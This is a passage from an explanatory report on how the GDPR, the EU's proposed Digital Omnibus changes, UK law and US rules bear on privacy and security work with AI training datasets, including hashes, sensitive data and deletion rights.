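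The hashes that protect CommonPool's users from substituted images also reduce privacy slightly. Unlike a dose, a passport scan can't be guessed from its hash, but anyone who already has the scan can use the hash to prove that it was in the dataset.

As with LAION-5B, researchers could find this material only because the dataset was public. Private datasets collected from the same web pages probably contain many of the same documents, so publication did not cause all of the harm. Letting vetted auditors search the files on the developer's premises would have exposed far fewer passports than publishing the dataset did, though Hong and colleagues might never have received permission to look.

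### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR's rules on training, but the current rules still apply. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, whose AI Act amendments are already law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

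The Council had changed its mind about AI. In April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, a draft opposed the Commission's clause on training models under legitimate interest. The October text includes a version of it as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main provisions:

| Subject | Council's position | Likely effect on security |
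|---|---|---|
| AI training | Companies may rely on legitimate interest, and people keep the right to object | Less legal doubt about holding the data, but no new duty to record its source |
| Sensitive data | May be present only incidentally, and companies must delete what they find or, if they cannot, keep it out of outputs | Discourages companies from looking closely |
| Pseudonymised data | Not personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, while processors remain covered | Easier sharing with independent auditors |
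| Breaches | Report only those likely to cause high risk, within 96 hours instead of 72 | Fewer reports of altered records |

The rule on sensitive data responds to a real problem. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that if a company collects a mixed set of data as a block, a single sensitive item can make it unlawful to process the whole set unless an exception applies. A strict reading would prohibit almost any large web crawl. The Council's solution is more workable, but a company that searches its data thoroughly for poisoned records will also find more medical and political details that it then has to delete. Lawmakers could fix this by letting the company hold such details under restriction until the security check is complete.

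Critics object mainly to the clause on training. The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the clause would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding people's rights, and that its safeguards only repeat existing law. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because relying on legitimate interest requires it. The clause's reference to the existing legal basis supports Cornelißen's reading. But noyb is right that the safeguards add little, and none would help an investigator trace where the data came from.

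Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in October that its political groups were still far from agreement, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council cannot begin until Parliament has one. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text in the Council, although noyb names Germany as a supporter.

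The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data has met strong resistance. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states and the EU's data-protection bodies opposed it. The separate article on pseudonymisation brings back part of the idea.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the same basic duties and right to erasure as the EU's version, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made security work somewhat easier. The Act names network security as an example of a legitimate interest. It also removes the balancing test when a company needs to use personal data to detect, investigate or prevent crime, which could include an intruder's tampering with a training set.

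The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's consumer privacy law gives residents a right to have their data deleted, but a business can refuse when it reasonably needs the data to help ensure security and integrity. The GDPR's right to erasure has no explicit security exception, and adding one would settle much of the uncertainty about the patient's record. But the Californian exception is easier to abuse, since a company could describe almost any data as useful for security.

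American regulators have gone at least as far as European ones in acting against models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum, which had misled users about face recognition, delete models it had developed with their pictures. For health records, US federal guidance treats a hash made without a secret key as an identifying detail, because a recipient could work out the original. A hospital that wants to use hash trees would therefore need to salt its records in the United States as well as in Europe.
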